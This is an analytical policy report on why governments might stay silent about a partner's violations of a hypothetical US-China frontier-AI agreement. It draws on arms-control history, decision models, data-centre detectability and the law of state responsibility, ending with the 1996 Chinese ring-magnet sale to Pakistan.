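# Why governments might overlook a partner's violations of an AI agreement

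## From detecting a violation to accusing a partner

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would commit governments to limit, or at least disclose, some of their work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Researchers have drafted several such agreements. The usual worry is that a party might secretly train or run a model that the agreement forbids or requires it to declare, and much of the technical literature is about how to detect such covert AI work. A government that detects it still has to decide whether to say so, and arms-control practitioners have long complained that governments ignore violations they would rather not confront.

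Here, overlooking a violation means having evidence of it and staying silent, playing it down, or raising it only in private to no effect. A partner is any other party to the same agreement, whether ally or rival. Five features of frontier AI competition could make overlooking a partner's violation more attractive. The same chips and data centres serve both permitted and forbidden work, and private firms do most of that work. The government with the evidence may have commercial ties with the suspect. It may fear that an accusation would set off a race, and its leaders may have staked their reputations on the agreement.

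No binding international limit on frontier AI exists as of December 2026. So far, the United States and China have agreed on a channel for AI incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They have also agreed to keep humans involved in major military AI decisions, but neither side has explained how to put this into practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Evidence about how governments treat cheating therefore has to come from analogous cases, chiefly nuclear, chemical and biological arms control.

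### Monitoring and verification

Arms controllers distinguish monitoring from verification. Monitoring means gathering information about what a party is doing, while verification means judging, at the political level, whether that information shows compliance. Ifft, who worked on inspections for the US government, sets out this distinction in *Witness for the Prosecution*. Inspection teams only monitor. They may report an "ambiguity", but they leave it to their governments to declare a "violation", partly because that judgment may depend on information that nobody at the site has seen.

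The test-ban talks of early 1963 show how political that judgment can be. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Mark Daley (2026) retells the episode as a warning for AI in *Proving the Negative* and points out that neither number came from a seismologist. Each reflected how much doubt a government would accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

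Officials can conclude that a partner is cheating without accusing it. They can record the finding in a classified assessment and tell nobody outside the government. The US State Department reports to Congress on other countries' compliance in classified and unclassified versions, so even regular reports can contain findings that the public never sees.

### Iklé's question

The strategist Fred Iklé, later head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked in the January 1961 issue of *Foreign Affairs* what comes after detection. He had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a potential violator that expects to gain more from cheating than it would lose from the consequences. Even perfect monitoring is of little use against a state that expects to talk its way out of the penalty or withstand it.

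Iklé distinguished two military responses to a violation, as Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Restorative measures recreate the situation that would have existed without the agreement. They deter weakly, because a cheat gains if undetected and is no worse off than before if caught. Punitive measures leave the cheat worse off, but they also burden the injured state with higher defence spending and the risk of sharper military competition. Iklé doubted that governments would reliably accept these burdens. An injured party might prefer to protect "long-term policies which seem more promising and important than countering an accomplished evasion".

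A government that has reached a finding of cheating can do one of several things:

- say nothing;
- protest in private, through diplomats or a standing commission;
- acknowledge the facts but play them down, for instance as a clerical lapse or a dispute over wording;
- accuse the partner in public;
- impose penalties, which in Ifft's account run from mild rebukes through economic and political sanctions to military action.

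Private protest is often a sensible first step. Ifft recommends exhausting quiet diplomacy before making public charges, because the first aim is to get the offender to stop. Private protest becomes overlooking when the offender carries on and the government lets the matter rest, but outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart. The commissions that handled compliance disputes under the US-Soviet nuclear treaties, for example, met in secret. Ifft judges that they were generally effective, while a US defense secretary quoted by Roberts called one of them "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept". Secrecy let the parties speak frankly, but it also kept others from checking which description was right.

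A government's silence about a violation is not always a failure. Ifft separates technical or unintentional breaches, such as missed deadlines and incorrect data, from violations that could alter a military balance, and technical breaches are so common that a zero-tolerance policy would find many countries in violation, including the United States. Silence matters here when the breach is large enough that the other side would act differently if it knew.

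A government may stay silent about a violation for reasons unrelated to AI. It may want to protect its intelligence sources, hope that the problem will go away or that someone else will deal with it, or fear that any response would make things worse.

Research on AI agreements has so far concentrated on the steps before Iklé's question. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) find that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) review eight proposals and judge that facilities nobody is trying to hide are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Their analysis ends at detection and does not specify a response. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements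 About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) also leaves enforcement out of scope.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists escalating options for a state whose evidence is inconclusive. The state can ask for clarification, then focus its investigation on the suspect site or staff, then seek more intrusive checks than the rules normally allow. In an extreme case, it can demand that the suspect switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the inquiry. It can also impose part of a penalty, so that a partner cannot commit a large violation through many small, ambiguous ones. These options let a cautious government act without making a public accusation, but it still has to decide to use them, and even a request for clarification tells the partner that it is under suspicion.

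The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a procedure for raising suspected violations. A concerned party notifies the suspect and the treaty's executive council. The suspect has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. If the council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, order the surrender of AI hardware or call for sanctions, and the draft also permits sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. These provisions are fast and severe by the standards of arms control, but a party "may" raise a concern and is not obliged to. Inspecting a suspected site also requires the council's consensus, and the council's first members are the United States and China, so if one suspected the other, it would need the suspect's consent to inspect.

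### A reference agreement

Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, describes a hypothetical bargain between the United States and China that is a useful example here. Daley assumes rather than shows that the two governments could want such an agreement.

Under the agreement, a country may carry out an AI training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on covered chips only if it declares the run in advance and the run is monitored. The agreement sets no limit on what either side may build, but it gives each side warning of the other's large runs. That warning is useful if neither side expects a small lead to turn into a lasting monopoly. A state that expected its lead to become decisive would have little reason to join.

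National law in each country would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run technical secretariat would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories and other monitoring data, and would request access when the figures did not match. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access, but treats the response to violations as a requirement that designers have not yet met.

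Suppose one of the two governments comes to believe that the other is carrying out a large undeclared training run. The evidence might be a power reading, an intercepted message or a gap in a chip inventory. Timing matters because a government that discovers the run after the model has been trained and copied is too late to prevent it.

### The accusation threshold

A simple decision rule shows what that government has to weigh. The rule and its numbers are illustrations made up for this report, not findings about how any government behaves, and the units are arbitrary.

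Let *p* be the government's confidence, between 0 and 1, that the violation is real. Let *G* be what it gains from a correct accusation compared with silence: the partner may stop, or other states may join in pressing it to. Let *F* be the cost of a false accusation. *K* is the cost of accusing at all, which the government pays whether it is right or wrong. If the violation is real, accusing yields *G* − *K*. If it is not, accusing yields −*F* − *K*. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives an expected value of *pG* − (1 − *p*)*F* − *K*, and this is better than silence when

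*p* > (*F* + *K*) / (*G* + *F*).

The right-hand side is the accusation threshold. With *G* = 10 and *F* = 6, a government that loses nothing by the act of accusing (*K* = 0) should accuse once its confidence passes 37.5%. If *K* rises to 4, the threshold becomes 62.5%, so a government that is 50% sure would accuse in the first case but not in the second, on the same evidence. When *K* reaches 10, equal to *G*, the threshold is 100% and no evidence is enough. Better evidence reduces the risk of incurring *F*, but does not reduce *K*.

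The arms-control record has a counterpart for each quantity. Iklé's question is largely about *G*, since exposing a violation gains little if nobody will punish it. *K* includes the higher defence spending and sharper competition that Iklé expected punishment to bring, as well as the exposure of intelligence sources. The nearest case for *F* is the Reagan administration's "Yellow Rain" charge that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. According to Roberts, the failure to win support for the charge led many allies to conclude that they could not trust Washington to keep its evidence straight. Later American accusations met more scepticism, whether or not this one was true.

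The rule treats the choice as a single moment, but a real government can wait for more evidence. Under Daley's agreement, waiting also raises the confidence a government needs before speaking. Suppose the government above, with *K* at 4, waits until its confidence has risen from 50% to 70%. If the run has nearly finished by then and *G* has fallen from 10 to 6, the threshold has risen from 62.5% to about 83%, so the case for speaking is still too weak.

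The same arithmetic applies to private protest, which has smaller downsides than a public accusation but usually gains less. If its *G* is 4, its *F* is 1 and its *K* is 0.5, it is better than silence once the government is more than 30% confident of a violation. A public accusation, with *G* at 10, *F* at 6 and *K* at 4, becomes better than private protest only above about 77%. On these made-up figures, a government could be 75% confident and still have good reason to keep its complaint private. That is reasonable if the complaint works. If it doesn't, 4 was too high a value for *G*, and the government has overlooked the violation while believing it has acted.

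The five features of AI competition affect different parts of the rule. Dual-use compute (AI chips and data centres that can serve both permitted and forbidden work) lowers *p* because an innocent explanation is nearly always available. The role of private firms also lowers *p* if the agreement binds governments, because the evidence may show that a company broke the rules without showing that its government ordered or knew of the breach. Both features make the threshold harder to reach without changing it.

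Commercial ties raise *K*, since the accuser puts its own trade and investment at risk even when the charge is true. *K* is also higher when a leader has presented the agreement as an achievement, because announcing a violation would hurt that leader politically.

Fear of a race can raise the threshold for an accusation in two ways. It raises *K* if an accusation could lead other states to abandon their own restraint, a danger central to one theory of why states help to conceal violations. It can also lower *G*, because stopping one partner's secret run is worth less if other states then start their own. If *K* rises from 4 to 6 and *G* falls from 10 to 8, with *F* still at 6, the threshold rises from 62.5% to about 86%.

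## Ambiguous evidence from dual-use computing power

A government that suspects a partner of an undeclared training run will probably start with physical evidence, because a large run needs thousands of chips, a building to hold them and a great deal of electricity. Satellites and intelligence services can often find all three. But a charge of cheating under an agreement like Daley's depends on what the chips are computing, which they can rarely determine from a distance.

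### What an outsider can see

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates how much outsiders can learn about a site by observing it. In *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the site has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips and 170 megawatts (MW) of electrical capacity for its computing equipment. Much of this comes from satellite images of the cooling equipment. The analysts concluded that one building had begun operating because its fans left coloured motion traces in an image and cars were parked out front. They inferred the chip models partly from which chips were available at the time. The profile does not cover what the chips are used for.

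Inferring a breach from such a profile takes several steps, and the later ones are less certain. The analyst must first establish that the building is an AI data centre, which is usually easy for a large site. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish one from a warehouse or factory: cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. The analyst must then estimate how many chips are inside. Epoch's team estimates how much heat the cooling equipment can remove, converts that into electrical power, and divides by the power that each chip and its supporting hardware draw. The team estimates that these power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time.

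AI developers rent much of their computing power, often on secret terms, so even a perfect analysis of a data center may not show who is using it.

The workload is even harder to determine, since companies train models, run experiments and serve customers on the same kinds of chip. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and half for inference, which means running finished models for users. Research and training had taken a larger share the year before. A developer can evidently change the balance between permitted and restricted work without constructing a new building. Daley adds that a single cluster may also be used for intelligence analysis and military programmes. Secrecy about a site is therefore weak evidence of a violation, because intelligence agencies and armed forces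 would want secrecy too.

### Distinguishability and integration

Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, so calling something "dual-use" explains little about whether states can control it. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe use two variables instead.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use or, for an AI agreement, forbidden use from permitted use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether developers develop them differently, whether owners deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it rises as the technology gains more uses and becomes cheaper. Other states need more information to detect cheating when distinguishability is low,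 but providing that information is riskier when integration is high, because an inspector who comes to check one activity may learn about many others.

The two political scientists scored 24 weapon technologies, some in more than one period. Five cases fell in what they call the "dead zone", where distinguishability is low and integration is high. Four of the five produced no arms control agreement. The exception was biotechnology, where states signed the Biological Weapons Convention but never gave it a verification system.

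Long-range military and space rockets, by contrast, became easier to distinguish. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, largely because the Soviet military and space programmes used the same boosters and launch facilities and Moscow refused the inspections that Washington wanted. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting military missiles in hardened silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known open sites. US intelligence could easily tell them apart, and Washington stopped demanding inspections. Military and civilian biotechnology have not separated in this way. In Daley's example, a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

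| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos (long-range rockets since 1970) | High: military missiles and space rockets differ in design, site and fuel | Low: both do a few specialised jobs |
| Biotechnology (since 1953) | Low: weapons work can use the same equipment as medicine or brewing | Low in armed forces, high in the civilian economy |
| AI compute | Mixed: large sites are visible, but their workloads are not | High in the civilian economy and rising in armed forces |

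The scores for rockets and biotechnology come from Vaynman and Volpe, who did not score AI compute and whose data set leaves out components such as microprocessors. They do predict that AI will fall in the dead zone, but they mean military AI systems rather than training runs. Daley places training clusters between silos and fermenters. That seems right for large clusters, which are easy to find, like silos, but whose purpose is hard to determine, like that of fermenters.

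The theory is about whether states can reach agreements, and it does not directly predict how they treat violations. In its strongest form, it implies that governments will not reach an AI agreement at all. It is relevant to overlooked violations if governments sign one anyway and, as with biological weapons, include only weak checks. A government that suspected a violation would then need more access to find out whether one had occurred, and integration would make that access harder to ask for.

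The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons show how this can happen. By the late 1970s both superpowers had, or were building, spacecraft that could approach a satellite to repair or wreck it. Inspections might have helped to show which purpose a spacecraft served, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the information they disclosed could create "an unacceptable risk". Inspectors at an AI data centre might likewise learn how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work. A government that asks to inspect its partner's clusters should expect the same request in return. Officials who would rather not pursue a suspicion therefore have a defensible reason not to.

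### How large a hidden cluster could be

A partner might also build a secret site. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that outsiders can mostly find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, is based on a satellite-image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer. The classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size.

Cooling explains most of the difference. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chiller plants that would look odd on a building of that size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Power records are also ambiguous. A constant 10 MW load stands out to an electricity company, but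 smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw power steadily too.

These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that when owners do try, observers cannot rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They warn that the 10 MW figure rests on a single open-source analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

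A cluster in this range would be small by current standards but could still break an agreement. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Data centers*, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 15 times the upper end of the range. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second at its peak. If 100,000 of them ran at 40% of that rate, an illustrative assumption, they would perform 8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The four draft agreements that cap training set the limit between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. The hidden cluster would pass the lowest limit in about three and a half hours and the highest in about five months. A cluster of 10,000 would take about a day and a half to pass the lowest and four years to pass the highest.

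### Counting chips

Counting chips is another way to look for hidden capacity, but the results can also be ambiguous. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese owners as a group and about 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Investigators could probably trace many of these, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would be about half a percent of the world total, so an inventory would have to be very accurate to show that they were missing.

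Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located only 15% of the chips at particular sites. That figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 large American sites in late 2025. Coverage has since improved, and by 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States, however, so the database would help an American official looking for a Chinese violation less than it would help a Chinese official looking for an American one.

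Chip inventories also have gaps, whether or not a party is violating the agreement. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership rather than use, and its Chinese totals leave out smuggled chips. A secret cluster could cause a mismatch in the records, but so could smuggling, stock waiting in a warehouse, or a delay between delivery and installation.

### Disagreement about what counts as a breach

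Suppose that investigators do find out what a cluster is running. The parties may still disagree about whether it breaks the rules.

Most proposals limit the amount of computation, which is measurable but only loosely related to what a model can do. As training methods improve, a run under the limit can produce a model that the limit was meant to prevent. Research on better methods is also hard to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis that found developers had worked out about half of the innovations behind the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable, but notes that researchers often need much larger experiments to learn whether an idea works at scale.

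A developer can also divide a training run among several sites, companies or countries so that each part stays below the limit. Someone then has to decide which parts belong to the same run. Reasoning models also improve when they use more computation to answer a question, and Daley points out that this can add capabilities without a new training run.

Even the word "training" can be ambiguous. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model, and Reuters later reported that Huawei's Ascend chips had done some of the training. Training begins with a long, expensive stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens (fragments of text), followed by cheaper stages of refinement. Tech Buzz China notes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Huawei did not specify which stage had used its chips. Under a treaty, the stage could determine whether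 the run had to be declared.

A limit on measured capability would avoid some of these problems but raise another. Baker and colleagues note that even if inspectors can confirm that a model scores below a set level on a test, someone must still determine whether the test measures the danger the rule is meant to prevent. A government accused of exceeding the limit could argue that the test measured the wrong thing, and a partner that wanted to drop the matter could accept the argument.

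### One image, two readings

Bayes' rule shows how much room this kind of evidence leaves for interpretation. In its simplest form, the rule multiplies the odds that a suspicion is true by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the partner is cheating divided by the probability if the partner is not.

Suppose analysts put the chance that a site is hosting an undeclared training run at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A new satellite image then shows cooling towers on a small building. The analysts agree that a site with a hidden cluster would look like this 90% of the time, but they disagree about how often an innocent site would. One team compares the site with industrial plants and says 30%. The image is then three times as likely if the site has a hidden cluster as it is if the site is innocent, which raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. Another team compares the site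 with ordinary commercial buildings of the same size and says 3%. The image is then thirty times as likely, which raises the odds to 30 to 9, or 77%.

The numbers are illustrative, but the 3% is based on US government data cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. In that data, about 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The result depends heavily on which buildings an analyst treats as similar, and the analyst can't determine that from the image.

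With an accusation threshold of 62.5%, as in one of the earlier examples, the second team's reading would justify an accusation and the first team's would not. A government that does not want to accuse can adopt the first reading and describe it, truthfully, as the cautious one. It has other options too:

- It can start from a lower suspicion. If the initial chance was 1% rather than 10%, even evidence that is thirty times likelier under cheating raises it only to 23%.
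- It can treat separate clues as one. Three independent clues, each three times likelier under cheating, raise a 10% suspicion to 75%. If all three merely reflect the construction of a new building, they count once, and the figure is 25%.
- It can ask for another study, which is reasonable in itself but uses up time while the run continues.

An honest analyst might make any of these choices, so a government could overlook a violation without anyone lying. Outsiders would also have difficulty telling whether the government was overlooking a violation or being careful. The example shows only that this is possible. There is no binding agreement on frontier AI, so there is no record of a government doing it.

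Officials do not have this freedom with all evidence. An intercepted order to start the run might be a thousand times more likely if the partner were cheating than if it were complying. It would raise a 10% suspicion of cheating to 99%, and a 1% suspicion to 91%. Officials could still say nothing, but they could no longer give doubt as their reason.

### Sharper evidence

The importance of ambiguity therefore depends on how often governments can get evidence of that quality. Large AI training runs are easier to detect than biological weapons programmes. A run on the scale of today's largest models needs a site that is easy to spot from space, as well as builders, power contracts and many staff, whereas a biological weapons programme can use a fermenter in an ordinary plant. The most consequential AI violations are thus also the most likely to leave traces, at least until efficiency gains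 reduce the computing power they need.

Several proposed systems would check the workload at sites the parties already know about. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. One logs what chips do, using their built-in security features. Another taps the network connections between chips, and a third uses devices such as power meters to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

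The layers are valuable largely because they fail for different reasons. If a cheating state had a 20% chance of getting past each of three independent layers, it would have less than a 1% chance of getting past all three. A weakness shared by all the layers, such as a supplier that had tampered with all the equipment, would raise that chance towards 20%. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain possible to circumvent until engineers solve a long list of research problems. States could set up the personnel-based layers much sooner, but how well they worked would depend on the loyalty of the people involved.

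Nuclear arms control gives some grounds for optimism. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest verification systems for nuclear non-proliferation, arms limits and test bans. However, these systems faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and undiscovered violations would not appear in the record. Their weaker predecessors did fail. Inspectors in the early non-proliferation system concentrated on the facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Governments greatly strengthened the system after Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. An AI agreement would probably start with a weak system too, and ambiguity would be greatest in its first years.

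Strong inspection powers also help only if governments use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a party demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no party has ever made such a demand. Parties may have held back partly because they had no serious suspicions or preferred quieter methods, but the record also suggests that a government able to resolve a doubt may not want to.

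### Doubt in the hands of accusers

Ambiguity can serve hawks as well as governments that want to avoid a confrontation. Daley takes an example from Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification*, a study of why American arguments over checking compliance with arms control arise and persist. Around 1959, during the nuclear test-ban talks, the physicist Albert Latter calculated that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The effect was real, but its practical importance depended on the geology, the engineering and any other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest and argued that any remaining possibility of evasion ruled out a treaty. Supporters emphasised how hard the trick would be and what a state would risk by trying it.

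In a similar, more recent dispute, the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test, and the organisation that runs the test-ban treaty's monitoring network replied that it had detected no matching event. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* argues that such a dispute can be useful to Washington whether or not the accusation is true, for instance as a reason to keep its own testing options open. An article in *Proceedings* (2025), by contrast, accepts a similar US charge, citing the State Department's conclusion that Russia has conducted undeclared nuclear tests since 1996. When the evidence is thin, it can be hard to tell a false alarm from a well-founded warning.

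Ambiguity widens the range of conclusions that officials can defend, and they choose an end of that range based on their other interests. Ambiguity alone does not push a government towards silence, because a government that wanted to leave an AI agreement could look at the same cooling towers and settle on 77%.

### Rules of evidence agreed in advance

The parties could narrow that range before any dispute over a violation. According to Daley, an agreement would need to specify how large an undeclared training run the monitoring system must be able to detect, how quickly and with what probability. It would also need to specify how to add up the parts of a distributed run, and when training has become efficient enough that the limit needs revising.

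Technical experts from both sides could then test the monitoring methods together and publish error rates. In the cooling-tower example, they would agree beforehand on how often an innocent site produces the same image, so a government could no longer pick 30% or 3% after seeing whose site it was. Daley also recommends independent replication, disclosure of who funds the tests, and a trusted panel for sensitive results. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent. Its members spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. AI changes too fast for that timetable, so Daley suggests short cycles of testing and revision.

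An agreement can also make failure to cooperate a violation in its own right, as Baker and colleagues point out. The accuser would then not have to prove what the chips were doing, only that it had asked for access under the agreed procedure and the partner had not provided it by the deadline.

Agreed rules have drawbacks. A government that wants to cheat can see from a precise threshold how far it can go, and error rates go out of date as concealment improves. Governments may also prefer vague standards because these leave them free to accuse or stay silent. However, a missed deadline is much harder to explain away than a row of cooling towers. A government that ignored a missed deadline could not plausibly claim to be waiting for better intelligence.

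## Private firms and the question of who is responsible

Suppose both sides accept that a large undeclared training run took place and that the agreement did not allow it. If a private company carried it out, its government can deny any involvement. The accuser then has to establish attribution, which means showing that a government directed an act, knew of it or is legally responsible for it. Deniability is a government's ability to disown an act credibly enough that others can accept the denial.

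A treaty between governments binds governments. A company that trains a forbidden model may break its own country's law, but whether its country has broken the treaty depends on what officials did. There are four possibilities:

- The government ordered the run or closely directed it.
- The government knew about the run and let it continue.
- The government did not know, because it failed to look.
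- The government looked, and the company deceived it.

All four cases can look the same from abroad because the building, the chips and the power draw are identical. They differ only in what officials and executives said to each other, which satellites can't detect.

This can greatly weaken a charge. In one of the earlier illustrative cases, a government should accuse once it is 62.5% confident. Suppose it is 90% sure that a company carried out a forbidden run and thinks that, if so, there is a 40% chance that the company's government ordered the run or knew of it. Its confidence in a charge against that government is then 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. Better monitoring of the chips would barely help, since even certainty about the run would raise the figure only to 40%.

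### The law of state responsibility

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted the general rules on state responsibility in August 2001. The text appears in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but courts and tribunals rely on them heavily. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations.

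"Attributable" has a narrow meaning here. Milanovic (2020) describes attribution as the law treating some people's conduct as the conduct of a state. A company's conduct is not attributable to a government merely because the government knew about it.

Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility covers state organs, such as ministries, armies and local authorities. Article 5 adds bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when they act in that capacity. Under Article 7, the state is responsible for the actions of both even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. A military laboratory that hid a training run from its own president would therefore put its state in breach of a ban on such runs, but a private company that did the same would not.

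Article 8 is the main way to hold a state responsible for a private company's conduct. It applies when the company is actually acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a demanding test for control in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States over the contras, a rebel force that Washington had funded and supported. The court held the United States responsible for its own support but not for the contras' abuses in general, because that would have required proof that it had effective control over the operations in which the abuses took place. By that standard, subsidies or a government seat on the board would not make an AI company's training run an act of the state. State ownership would not be enough either, according to *State responsibility for acts of SOEs*, a legal summary from the Berne Union, an association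 of export-credit insurers.

Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. In the classic example, the Tehran hostage case, the International Court of Justice did not treat the militants' initial attack on the US embassy in November 1979 as Iran's act. The occupation became Iran's act once Iran's leaders endorsed it and kept it going. The same rule might apply to a government that took over a company's illicit model and publicly defended the project, but probably not to one that quietly tolerated it.

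The court also found that Iran had failed in its duty to protect the embassy. This was a failure of due diligence, the duty to take reasonable steps to prevent others from causing a prohibited harm. A state that fails in this duty is responsible for its own omission, which may be a lesser charge, but not for the private conduct itself.

The 2001 articles do not create a duty of due diligence. The International Law Commission (2001) explains in its commentary that they leave the content of obligations to treaties and other sources of law. Under Article 14, a state that has a duty to prevent an event breaches it when the event occurs, and remains in breach while the event continues. The drafters of an AI agreement would do well to include a duty of due diligence, because it is unclear how far general international law requires a government to supervise its companies' training runs.

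| What the government did | Rules that may apply | What an accuser has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered or directed the run | Article 8, or Articles 4 and 5 if a state body carried it out | Instructions for this run, or control over it |
| Knew and allowed it | A duty to prevent, and Article 11 if the government later adopts the run as its own | Knowledge and the means to stop it |
| Failed to look | A duty to prevent that includes active supervision | That reasonable supervision would probably have found the run |
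| Was deceived by a company | Usually none, if the government took reasonable care | A failure of care, unless the treaty makes the state answerable anyway |

A government that wants to avoid a quarrel can choose the most innocent interpretation, as it can with ambiguous satellite images. Here, most of the evidence against that interpretation is in the suspect government's own files.

### The ring magnets sold to Pakistan

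The United States faced this kind of choice in 1996, four years after China joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). On 5 February, the *Washington Times* disclosed intelligence that a Chinese company had sold 5,000 ring magnets to the A.Q. Khan Research Laboratory at Kahuta in Pakistan. The magnets fit the bearings at the top of gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had no safeguards on the Kahuta plant. *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a Congressional Research Service report from September 1996, valued the deal at about $70,000. The company reportedly delivered the magnets in three shipments between December 1994 and mid-1995.

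Kan (2006), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, identifies the seller as the China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation, a subsidiary of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation. The State Council, China's cabinet, headed by Premier Li Peng, directly controlled the parent company. Even with a seller this closely tied to the government, rather than a private firm, the argument in Washington was still about how much the government had known.

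American officials disagreed about whether Chinese officials had approved the sale. CIA director John Deutch reportedly told a White House meeting that officials at some level probably had, and Defense Secretary William Perry agreed. Officials from the Commerce and Treasury Departments and the US Trade Representative's office replied that there was no solid proof. Boeing and Westinghouse had warned the White House that sanctions would hurt their business in China. The administration considered imposing sanctions and then waiving them, or confining them to the China National Nuclear Corporation. At the end of February, Secretary of State Warren Christopher had the Export-Import Bank suspend financing for deals in China for a month while he sought more information.

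A Chinese vice foreign minister did not deny the sale but called it "peaceful nuclear cooperation". In the negotiations, China refused to confirm or deny it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions*. Chinese officials said any such deal would have been a routine commercial transaction, unlikely to interest top officials. They also argued that ring magnets were not on the NPT regime's list of components restricted for export. The Americans conceded this but said the sale violated the treaty's spirit. US officials later said China's leaders had insisted they did not know about the transfer.

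That last statement mattered because American law would have required Christopher to impose sanctions if he determined that China had "willfully" exported the technology. On 10 May the State Department announced that there was no evidence that the Chinese government had willfully aided or abetted Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, and that sanctions were not warranted. The Export-Import Bank returned to normal lending. The next day, China's foreign ministry stated that "China will not provide assistance to unsafeguarded nuclear facilities". The statement did not mention ring magnets, and China had reportedly rejected repeated American requests for a broader public pledge.

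The US administration accepted that a Chinese company had sold ring magnets for use in uranium enrichment, but it found too little evidence against China's leaders. This deniability helped both governments. China avoided sanctions without admitting to anything, while Washington avoided a trade dispute and obtained a promise without having to deny the sale. A State Department report in January 1997 confirmed that "a Chinese entity" had transferred a large number of the magnets.

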